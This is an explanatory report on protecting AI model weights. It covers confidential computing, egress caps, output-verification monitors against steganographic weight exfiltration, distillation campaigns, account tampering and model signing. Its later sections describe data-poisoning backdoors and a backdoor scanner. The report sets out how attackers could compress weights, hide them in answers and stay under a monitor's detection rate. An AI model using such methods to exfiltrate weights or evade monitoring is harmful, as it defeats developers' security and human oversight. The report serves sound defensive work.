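A server normally loads a model by fetching the encrypted file, obtaining the data key and decrypting the weights in its main memory. It then copies the weights to the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The weights stay there unencrypted for as long as the server answers requests.

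According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the host's operating system could read model weights, as could the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines. Another customer with sufficient privileges on the same computer could also read them, as could a person with physical access to the computer.

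An attacker with administrator rights on such a server can therefore copy the weights from memory without using the encrypted file or the key service. The key service receives no unusual request, because the server obtained the key legitimately when it started. A popular model runs on many servers, and the attacker needs access to only enough of them to hold one complete copy.

SP 800-53 offers little help with protecting weights while they are in use. Its baselines require encryption in storage and in transit, but not during processing. Their closest control, SC-39 (process isolation), keeps programs from reading each other's memory. The operating system normally enforces this isolation, so someone who controls the operating system can bypass it.

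### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect the weights. The processor creates a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The developer releases the key to the weights only after checking what is running inside it. On a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, this works roughly as follows.

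1. **Root of trust.** During manufacture, the maker gives each chip a secret key that software cannot read, and vouches for it with a certificate. Everything later depends on this key.

2. **Measured boot.** As the environment starts, the hardware records a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original.

3. **Remote attestation.** The developer's key service sends the server a fresh random number. The chips return their recorded hashes together with the number, signed with keys that trace back to the root of trust. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The service checks one report from the Intel processor and another from the NVIDIA GPU.

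4. **Key release.** The service compares the hashes with its list of approved software. If they match, it sends the data key in a form that only the attested environment can open. If the host's administrator has started a modified program, the hash differs and the key stays where it is.

5. **Loading.** The confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights in memory that the processor encrypts with keys unavailable to the host. It encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU.

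6. **Running.** The accelerators encrypt what they send to each other. This matters for large models because a terabyte of weights needs at least six of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, each of which has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If an approved program has a flaw that lets a user download the weights, the hashes will still match and the service will release the key. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can also obtain the weights, so the developer has to guard that list as carefully as the key.

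The method suits customer-facing servers better than research clusters, because serving software changes in planned releases that a team can review, while researchers may alter their code many times a day. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, observes that current efforts focus on inference even though training involves equally sensitive material. The method helps most when the developer doesn't own the machines. With it, a cloud company that hosts a developer's model, as Amazon does through Bedrock, could run the model without letting its own administrators read the weights.

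### What current accelerators provide

Developers can already buy or rent NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which have a confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites Google Cloud's documentation for virtual machines that use this mode. The table compares an ordinary server with a Blackwell server in confidential mode.

| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | Confidential mode |
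|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Readable by the host's administrator | Encrypted with keys the host doesn't have |
| Link from processor to GPU | Readable | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Readable by privileged software on the host | Closed to the host |
| Links between GPUs | Readable | Encrypted |

The entry for GPU memory is uncertain because sources differ. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but leave it out of their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, treat data in accelerator memory as unencrypted during computation and therefore in need of protection against physical tampering. It is safer to assume only that the hardware stops the host from reading unencrypted weights. That is enough against a rogue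 administrator working remotely, but may not be against someone who can open the server and probe the chip.

Thiergart and colleagues identify three gaps in current products. Vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the processor's trusted environment to isolate its memory and verify its code, so an attacker who breaks Intel's protection does not have to defeat NVIDIA's separately. Finally, current products cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data.

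The last gap has two possible remedies. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the user's need to trust the main processor and has the accelerator attest to the sequence of tasks it runs. Alternatively, a developer could restrict the accelerator to a few large, pre-checked operations that cannot leak data alone or in combination. This wouldn't require a chip maker's cooperation, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that it could make the developer's own software more complex.

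The slowdown from confidential mode is now fairly well understood, at least on a single machine. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with the mode on and then off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput. Standard software without adjustments lost 30 to 40%, and training lost 10 to 13%.

The GPUs calculate at almost full speed in either mode, and the delay comes from communication. Each instruction from the processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it travels through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test of text generation, each step required about 181 such instructions and took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When the researchers bundled the instructions to send them all at once, the step took only 1.04 times as long. *The Serialized Bridge*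 (2026) also traces the loss to the connection between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, and reports that matrix multiplication on the newer B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed.

A slowdown of 1 to 3% is small for a company protecting an asset worth billions, so speed is no longer a good reason to leave customer-facing models unprotected. The training figure is less informative because it comes from one machine. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, and frontier training needs a great deal of it. They also assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its speed.

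Confidential mode has drawbacks that throughput figures don't measure. It deliberately disables detailed timing and profiling tools, which engineers use to find faults, because these tools could leak protected data. Gekker and colleagues also mention that it is difficult to manage keys at scale and to investigate an incident when nobody can look inside the environment.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

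A hardware security module can use a cryptographic key without releasing it. Gekker and colleagues describe a proposal to do the same for model weights with a device called a secure weight module. The device would store the weights and perform all the computation inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would take in and return text, and would have no command for reading the weights.

The proposed chip would have a memory for weights that can be written only once, and a separate memory for inputs, intermediate values and outputs. Fixed pathways between the two would prevent weights from reaching the area from which results leave. The chip would run only the operations that inference requires, and an independent monitor would raise a fault if it detected any others.

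The argument for such a device is that it removes most of what an attacker could exploit. A confidential server depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and Gekker and colleagues think it might be simple enough for engineers to prove some of its security properties mathematically.

This module would be hard to build because it would need the equivalent of a full GPU, whereas existing security modules contain fairly simple chips. The current US standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, was not written explicitly with state attackers in mind. Leading firms estimate that resisting such attackers would take 18 months to four years of development. Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. By then, a chip designed around today's model architecture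 might not suit the models that developers want to run.

A more basic objection is that a model's answers reveal something about the model. Decades of research support the claim that a security module's outputs don't reveal its keys, but no comparable body of work exists for inference. The module would therefore not prevent distillation. It could return less detail, add noise or look for suspicious patterns of requests, but the first two make the service less useful to honest customers. Gekker and colleagues regard this leakage as an open problem that must be solved before the module can deliver its full benefit.

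The module would also leave training unprotected. Training constantly changes the weights, and write-once memory can't be changed, so a complete copy would have to exist on other machines before anyone could load it into the module. Attackers would have good reason to target the training cluster. Secure weight modules may eventually be the best protection for finished models in hostile places, such as a customer's building, but a developer can't plan its current security around them.

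### What the cryptographic results of late 2026 change

Developers normally encrypt stored weights with a symmetric method such as AES, which uses the same secret key to lock and unlock the data. They usually wrap the data keys with symmetric methods too. Public-key methods, which use a pair of related keys, let two machines agree on a shared secret when they connect. They also produce the signatures on attestation reports, certificates and approved software. Quantum computers threaten today's public-key methods far more than symmetric ones. In *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST draft, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) did not expect to replace the symmetric standards. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, the final report in October 2026 set out plans to discourage vulnerable public-key methods after 2030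 and disallow them after 2035.

Two sets of AI discoveries have since made the move to post-quantum methods more urgent. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack falls far short of breaking them. The other discoveries are weaknesses in cryptography already in use. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the details, but say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and that they aim to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. On 3 December, NIST (2026) reaffirmed its confidence in the standards and urged organisations to speed up the transition, starting with high-risk systems. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable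 cryptography* reports that NIST will publish an earlier retirement schedule but has not yet given dates.

This means that stored checkpoints encrypted with AES can stay as they are. The connections that carry weights and the signatures that control key release should be among the first things to change. An attacker can record an encrypted transfer now and decrypt it years later, when the model may have lost most of its commercial value but would still have its dangerous capabilities. A forged signature would be useful immediately because it could make an attacker's machine look like an approved one. Replacing these methods includes upgrading hardware security modules, and CIRG recommends designs that let developers quickly replace any one method that fails.

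## How can limits on outbound traffic stop weights from leaving?

An attacker who copies weights from a server's memory still has to get them out of the developer's network. Because the weights are large, a cap on outbound traffic can stretch the transfer from minutes to months, which gives the developer time to notice. The cap works best combined with ordinary rules about which connections a machine may make.

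### Blocking outbound traffic by default

Two controls in SP 800-53 cover these rules. AC-4 (information flow enforcement) requires an organisation to decide which information may travel between which systems, and to enforce that decision. For example, a developer might let checkpoints move from the training cluster to the inference servers but never to office laptops. SC-7 (boundary protection) requires the organisation to monitor and control traffic at the edge of its network and at important boundaries inside it.

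Many networks restrict incoming connections but let the machines inside contact almost anything outside. A refinement of SC-7 in the moderate and high baselines instead requires the boundary to block all traffic except what staff have approved. This suits machines that hold weights, because they need few outside connections. If an intruder's program tries to send a checkpoint to an unapproved server, the connection fails and the attempt can trigger an alert.

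Rules about destinations are weaker when many customers share an approved destination. If a cluster may write to a cloud storage service, an attacker could rent space on the same service and send the weights there. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a control for this case, a cloud policy that blocks writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Some machines have to send data to strangers, and the developer can only limit how much those machines send.

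### The arithmetic of a cap

A password takes up a few bytes and a long contract perhaps 100 kilobytes. Any cap on outbound traffic loose enough for a business to operate would let both through within seconds. Two terabytes of weights are 20 million times the size of that contract, so the same cap can delay them for a long time.

To find out how long, start with the size of the file. A model with N parameters stored at b bits each takes up N × b bits, or N × b / 8 bytes. If the thief can compress the file by a factor of c, the amount to send falls to N × b / (8 × c). Dividing by r, the number of bytes per second that can leave unnoticed, gives the time in seconds:

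t = N × b / (8 × r × c)

The weights of a hypothetical model with two trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up two terabytes. An unrestricted ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit them in 27 minutes. If the developer limited outbound traffic to 100 kilobytes per second, the transfer would take about 231 days, or about 29 days if the thief first compressed the weights eightfold. To make stealing the compressed weights take a year, the developer would have to keep outbound traffic below about 8 kilobytes per second.

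The rate r is the total over every route out of the network. If a thousand servers could each leak 100 kilobytes per second, all two terabytes would leave in under six hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger, in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. A developer therefore needs to cap the total traffic leaving the network as well as the traffic leaving each machine. Legitimate bulk transfers, such as delivering a new model to a cloud partner, need exceptions to the cap, each with its own approval and expiry date.

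The cap should also cover encrypted checkpoints. Well-encrypted data can't be compressed, so an encrypted copy would take the full 231 days to send out. However, the decryption key is so short that no cap could stop it from leaving.

### How much a thief could compress the weights

Developers often compress models, typically by a factor of two to four, to make them cheaper to run. They need the compressed model to work well immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training, and so can compress the model much further.

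*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests limits on outbound traffic against a hypothetical attacker who has already broken into an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot physically remove a disk. The developer inspects outgoing traffic and allows only as much as customers need. The attacker therefore has to hide the weights inside ordinary answers to accounts the attacker controls, and finish before the developer notices.

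Brown and colleagues compressed the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a reduction of about fourteenfold (they call it 16-fold). They then repaired the model using about 0.01% as much text as its original training. The repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same treatment, so the knowledge had survived in the compressed file.

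A larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at sevenfold compression and to 48.5% at about elevenfold. Brown and colleagues gave this model much less repair training, which may explain part of the loss. They also suggest that larger models are easier to compress, and that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might shrink 160-fold. But they measured only how closely the Llama model's compressed numbers matched the originals, and did not test whether the model still worked.

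A developer setting a cap should therefore plan for compression to about one bit per parameter, and treat 100-fold compression as possible but unproven. The invented model already stores its weights at 8 bits each, so eightfold compression would leave one bit per parameter, slightly less than the 1.15 bits that worked on the small Qwen model.

To estimate the effect on theft, Brown and colleagues assumed a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. They also assumed an attacker with 200,000 accounts, hidden data in a tenth of each answer, and 32-fold compression. The table applies their formula to these assumptions.

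| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The abstract's claim that compression cuts the time from months to days matches the second row. These figures are calculated, and 32-fold is more compression than either Qwen model underwent in the main tests. Still, the type of output matters at least as much as compression. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, voice and video. The servers holding its weights would then need to send out only text and could have a much lower cap.

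Slowing a theft helps only if the developer is likely to notice it. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, the developer of the hypothetical two-terabyte model would have a 21% chance of catching a 231-day transfer and a 3% chance of catching a 29-day one. With a 1% daily chance, the figures rise to 90% and 25%. A faster leak should also be easier to spot, an effect that Brown and colleagues acknowledge their calculation leaves out. Compressing terabytes on a hacked server might also attract attention.

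They consider strict upload limits one of the simplest and most effective defences, and credit the proposal to Greenblatt (2024). They also tested three changes to the weights. One, training a model to resist compression, made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Another, regularly rearranging the weights so that fragments stolen at different times don't fit together, looked more promising, but an attacker can undo much of the rearrangement mathematically.

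The third change was a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it without errors after further training. They did not test whether it would survive deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark could show which data centre a stolen copy came from, and so where to look for the intruder, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

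### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic announced limits on outbound traffic from its most sensitive systems in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as preliminary. Many of the more than 100 new controls in that programme followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic considered the limits on outbound traffic experimental.

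To set limits on outbound traffic, staff had to find out how data was leaving Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic says this improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It expected a larger benefit over time, as the limits became low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to remove weights undetected, even after compromising much else. It also saw the limits as preparation for possibly moving weights to networks with no outside connection.

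In February 2026, Anthropic described the effect more modestly, saying that the limits make removing "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". Its August report still included the limits among the ten main controls. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company redacted its caveats about six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have known gaps.

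None of these accounts gives the limit in bytes per second. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the figure secret, since an attacker who knew it could stay just below the limit. But without that figure, nobody outside the company can work out whether a theft would take days or years.

### Why answers remain a way out

A service that answers users can't set its outbound limit to zero. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and an attacker who controls the server can use those choices to hide data in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Simple filters catch long strings of digits or unnatural text, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that a capable attacker can avoid producing either.

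They propose checking whether the model really produced the answers that the server sent. This is possible because the randomness in a model's answers comes from a seed, a number that determines all the later random choices. The same model, prompt and seed should give the same answer. The check has four steps:

1. The gateway between the inference server and the internet records each prompt, answer and seed.
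2. A separate, isolated server picks a secret random sample of these records.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each prompt and answer, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. Security staff investigate if the differences are too large or too frequent.

Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the second server can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. However, even uncompromised servers sometimes produce different tokens. GPUs round numbers and may add them in a different order each time, which occasionally changes which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this affected about 2% of tokens. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide data within these differences.

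On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%, which would slow theft more than 200-fold. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, where theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. The example leaves out compression, and shrinking the weights fourteenfold would cut 200 days to about two weeks. It also assumes that, without the check, all traffic could carry stolen data. If only a tenth could, as Brown and colleagues assumed, the slowdown would be about 20-fold.

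The method also depends on the attacker having no other way to get the weights out and no control over the logs, the verifying server or the choice of sample. Rinberg and colleagues report the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. They also leave open how a developer should decide when many slightly suspicious tokens together justify an alarm.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises the alarm at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. The rule missed every simulated attack by an attacker who didn't know the seed, and it raised the alarm on every stream of honest traffic. The 2025 method classes a token as dangerous only if it is unlikely given the seed and falls outside the model's top few choices. The attacker used only top choices, which the method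 classes as merely suspicious. On honest servers, the differences sometimes involved lower-ranked tokens, which set off the alarm. Raising the alarm at any difference would not work either, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one.

Their alternative keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer, the verifier multiplies the score by

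1 + λ × (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a difference too wide for rounding to explain easily, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a difference, and λ is a weight that the verifier fixes before seeing the answer. On honest traffic, A averages no more than q, so the score doesn't tend to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 200 is at most one in 200. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for "too wide". After allowing for errors in estimating q, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and software resemble those used to estimate q.

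The new method caught every simulated attack by someone who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can confine the hidden data to close choices. On one Qwen model, the method caught every such attack that leaked 0.026 bits per token, but on another, where honest differences were more common, it caught none at 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers.

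At a leak rate of 0.03 bits per token, stealing the hypothetical two-terabyte model would take more than 500 trillion tokens, or about 67 trillion with eightfold compression. But a 32-byte encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, the length of a few long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such rates could slow bulk theft adequately but would not protect small secrets.

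In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it was running a prototype of a related check on its production inference to test whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one harmless fault. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the project was originally meant to detect attackers who modify a model after training. The prototype is good evidence that a large service can run such checks, but Anthropic's update gives no figure for how much hidden data could still get past them.

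### Distillation takes no weights

Distillation, training a new model on another model's answers, doesn't require a break-in and leaves the original weights where they are. Developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes large covert campaigns against Claude by companies based in China. The table shows the exchanges it attributes to five of them.

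| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That volume makes the two million pages of text a day in Brown and colleagues' scenario seem plausible, although a thief of weights would also have to control the server.

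Egress limits do little against distillation because the data leaves as answers to customer requests, which any cap has to allow. The amount of data can also be small. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company counts an attack as successful starting at roughly 10,000 transcripts. Even at 100 kilobytes each, those would total one gigabyte, or one two-thousandth of the invented model's weights. Replaying the answers wouldn't help either, because the model did produce them.

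Developers have to check who is asking and what the answers reveal. Anthropic searches account data for networks of fake customers, runs classifiers that recognise extraction attempts, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Claude also gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. In Anthropic's tests, defences of this kind clearly reduced what a copycat model gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The August report called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. It also acknowledged that making a model harder to copy through its answers makes stealing the weights more attractive.

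## How can tampering with accounts, code and weights be prevented or detected?

A cap on outbound traffic, access lists, key rules and the other settings that guard a model protect its weights only while an intruder can't change them. Whoever controls the right account can change them all, so a developer has to protect its accounts first, and then the code, data and files that make up a model.

### Changes to accounts

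An intruder with a stolen password wants access that will survive a password reset. They may create a new account, add the stolen one to a more powerful role, or register their own phone as a login device. They may also change the recovery email address to receive password reset links, or issue a key to a program, such as a fake backup tool. Programs normally log in without a phone prompt, so the key can keep working long after the employee has a new password.

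Under AC-2 (account management), an organisation must assign account managers, set conditions for joining a group or role, and require approval before anyone creates an account, according to Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management*. The moderate and high baselines add automation, which can notify account managers of every new, changed or removed account, as STIGViewer's *Automated System Account Management* explains. The notice should reach someone other than the administrator who made the change, because an intruder may be using that administrator's account.

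IA-5 (authenticator management) covers passwords, login devices and keys. It requires an organisation to verify the identity of anyone who receives one, and to have procedures for replacing lost ones and revoking stolen ones. A developer can apply this by asking for an existing login device before it accepts a new one, and by sending a warning to the old email address when someone changes the recovery details. An attacker can get around both measures if the help desk resets logins for any caller who sounds convincing.

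CM-3 (configuration change control) requires staff to review and approve changes to a system, and CM-5 (access restrictions for change) limits who can make them. In the billing engineer example, the internal tool did not meet CM-5 because any logged-in employee could edit the list of administrators. A safer design keeps the approved list in a code repository, where a second engineer must approve each edit. A program can then compare the live list with the approved one every few minutes. A name that appears only in the live list is a mistake or an intrusion, so staff should investigate it.

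### Logs that an intruder can't rewrite

These checks depend on records of who changed what, and an intruder with enough access will try to delete those records. AU-9 (protection of audit information) requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. STIGViewer lists log settings among the protected information, so switching logging off also counts as tampering.

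The high baseline requires cryptographic protection for logs as well as a separate system to store them. One common method includes a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so changing or deleting an entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the log system could recalculate the whole chain, so the developer should regularly copy the latest hash to a machine that the log's administrators can't change.

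Open Security Architecture also lists write-once media, a stricter refinement that none of the baselines includes. Storing every log this way would be expensive, but it would be reasonable for records of permission changes and weight reads, which take up little space. None of these methods stops an intruder from preventing new entries, so a server that suddenly stops logging should trigger an alert.

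### The intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected intruders in its corporate systems. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) gives the company's account of what they did:

1. The attackers tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, spacing out the attempts and sending them through home internet connections. They got into an account in an old test tenant, a separate space in Microsoft's cloud with its own users. The account didn't have multifactor authentication.
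2. They found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. It used OAuth, a standard that lets programs reach data with permissions of their own.
3. They created more OAuth applications, and a new user account to approve these applications in the corporate environment.
4. They used the old application to give the new ones a role with access to mailboxes.
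5. They logged in as the new applications and targeted corporate email accounts.

The third and fourth steps were tampering, and the mailbox role was also an elevation of privilege. Microsoft doesn't explain exactly how permissions crossed from the test tenant to the corporate one. SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024) infers, from outside Microsoft, that approving an application created a linked identity for it in the corporate tenant. The attackers could then add credentials to the application in the test tenant and use them to log in to the corporate tenant.

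The table matches each action with controls from SP 800-53. The warning signs in the last column come from Microsoft's guidance to its customers, except for the notice to account managers.

| Attackers' action | Control that could have prevented it | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed a test account's password | Multifactor authentication (IA-2) | Alert for password guessing across accounts |
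| Took over the old application | Removal of unused accounts and excess permissions (AC-2, AC-6) | Review of every application's permissions |
| Created applications and a user account | Approval of new accounts (AC-2) and limits on who can make changes (CM-5) | Notice to account managers |
| Granted the mailbox role | Dual authorisation (AC-3(2)) | Alert when any application receives this role |
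| Read email | Access to named mailboxes only (AC-6) | Alert when an application's email requests rise sharply |

Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped this attempt at the first step. Microsoft says its current policies would require it if a team set up the same tenant today, so the weakness was an old system that the newer policies did not cover. The old application's permissions mattered more, because a determined state group would probably have found another way into a test account. An AI developer's equivalent might be a forgotten evaluation tool that can still read every checkpoint.

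Microsoft found the attack in its logs of email activity. Searching for known malicious internet addresses would not have worked well, because the attackers constantly switched between addresses that ordinary households also used. Resetting the test account's password would not have been enough either. Microsoft warns that attackers who control OAuth applications can keep their access after losing the account they started with.

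### Hashes and signatures for code, data and weights

Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* explains that training software has to read files and send data between machines, so an attacker who altered model code could use the same functions to send out passwords or training data. Poisoned training data can teach a model to misbehave. Changing one number in a safety filter's settings may let dangerous requests through. A false evaluation result could persuade managers to release a model that failed its tests.

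CM-3 and CM-5 apply to all these assets, but staff also need a way to find changes that bypassed approval. They could compare hashes, the short fingerprints that confidential computing also relies on. But an attacker who can replace a weight file may be able to replace the hash published beside it, so developers add a digital signature:

1. The signer's software calculates a hash for every file in the model and lists the hashes with the file names.
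2. It signs the list with a private key that only the signer has.
3. Before loading the model, the recipient's software recalculates the hashes. Any altered, missing or added file produces a mismatch.
4. The software uses the matching public key to check the signature on the list, and confirms that the key belongs to the expected signer.

Without the identity check in the fourth step, an attacker could sign an altered model with their own key, and the signature would still be valid.

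Google (2023) proposed signing models in this way with Sigstore, a free signing system for open-source software. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a tool for signing models of any format or size. The tool belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, which says users can sign with Sigstore, a self-signed certificate or an ordinary key pair. With Sigstore, signers prove who they are through a login provider, so they have no long-lived key to guard. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the recipient then specifies which identity and login provider to expect. The security company HiddenLayer, which helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue has started using the format.

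Inside a company, the best place to check signatures is in the software that loads models. If an inference server loads only weights with a valid signature, an intruder who replaces a file in storage will cause an outage, which staff will notice quickly. The same rule can cover the safety filter and its settings.

### Provenance records and reproducible builds

A signature identifies who signed a file, but staff also need a provenance record, which lists the materials and process used to make it. For a checkpoint, this would include the hashes of the previous checkpoint and the training data, the version of the code, the settings and the machines. The training system should create and sign the record automatically, because an attacker who has stolen a researcher's account could otherwise sign a false one. Each record refers to the one before it, so staff can trace a finished model back to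 the start of training. SLSA applies the same idea to ordinary software.

Google recommends keeping records of both provenance and lineage, because poisoning can happen whenever someone collects, labels or cleans data. Lineage is the narrower record and covers only the datasets, the changes made to them and the resulting models. If a corrupt contractor introduces an error while labelling, a later signature can't reveal it, but lineage can show which models were trained on that contractor's work.

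Google also suggests running evaluations in a trusted execution environment and signing the results. The signed result should include the hash of the tested weights, because otherwise someone could attach a good result to a different model.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) lists several refinements of SA-10 (developer configuration management) for these purposes, including integrity verification, trusted generation and trusted distribution. None of the baselines includes these refinements, so a developer has to add them.

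A provenance record is only as trustworthy as the machine that made it. For ordinary software, one check is a reproducible build, in which two teams build a program from the same source code on separate machines and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, an attacker may have altered one of the machines, or the build may include something variable, such as the time. The teams have to remove all such variation before the comparison is useful.

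Training is much harder to reproduce. Small rounding differences between GPU calculations grow as training continues, so two runs without tampering can produce different weights. Repeating a frontier training run would also cost as much as the original. Developers can still use the method for the shorter steps around training, such as preparing a dataset or converting finished weights to a smaller format, if they write the software to give identical results. They could also rerun short stretches between checkpoints and look for differences too large for rounding to explain, though subtle tampering might cause differences no larger than those from rounding.

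### When bad weights have a valid signature

A signature confirms only that nobody has changed a model file since it was signed. If an intruder alters a checkpoint the day before the developer signs it, the developer will hash the altered file and sign the list of hashes, and every later check will succeed. Signing therefore can't confirm that a model is exactly what its creators intended, although Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes it as a way to do so. A provenance record might catch the alteration, because the hash of the signed file would differ from the one the training system recorded.

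Poisoned training data is harder to catch because a signed provenance record can accurately list a dataset that contains harmful pages. An outsider can publish such pages on their own website and wait for a developer to collect them, without stealing an account or changing the developer's files.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents a poisoning attack needs. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents taught a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour switched on by a particular phrase, called the trigger. Here, the backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

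The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

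So a larger training set doesn't reduce the danger, and checking a random sample of documents will almost certainly miss the poisoned ones. But the tested models were much smaller than frontier models, and the behaviours Souly and colleagues taught during initial training were simple, so the results don't show that 250 web pages could give a frontier model a complex hidden goal. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

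### Looking for hidden behaviour in weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft to find backdoors in finished models without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model often outputs training text in response. The scanner collects repeated phrases from 510 such attempts, then tests which ones change the model's internal activity and its answers.

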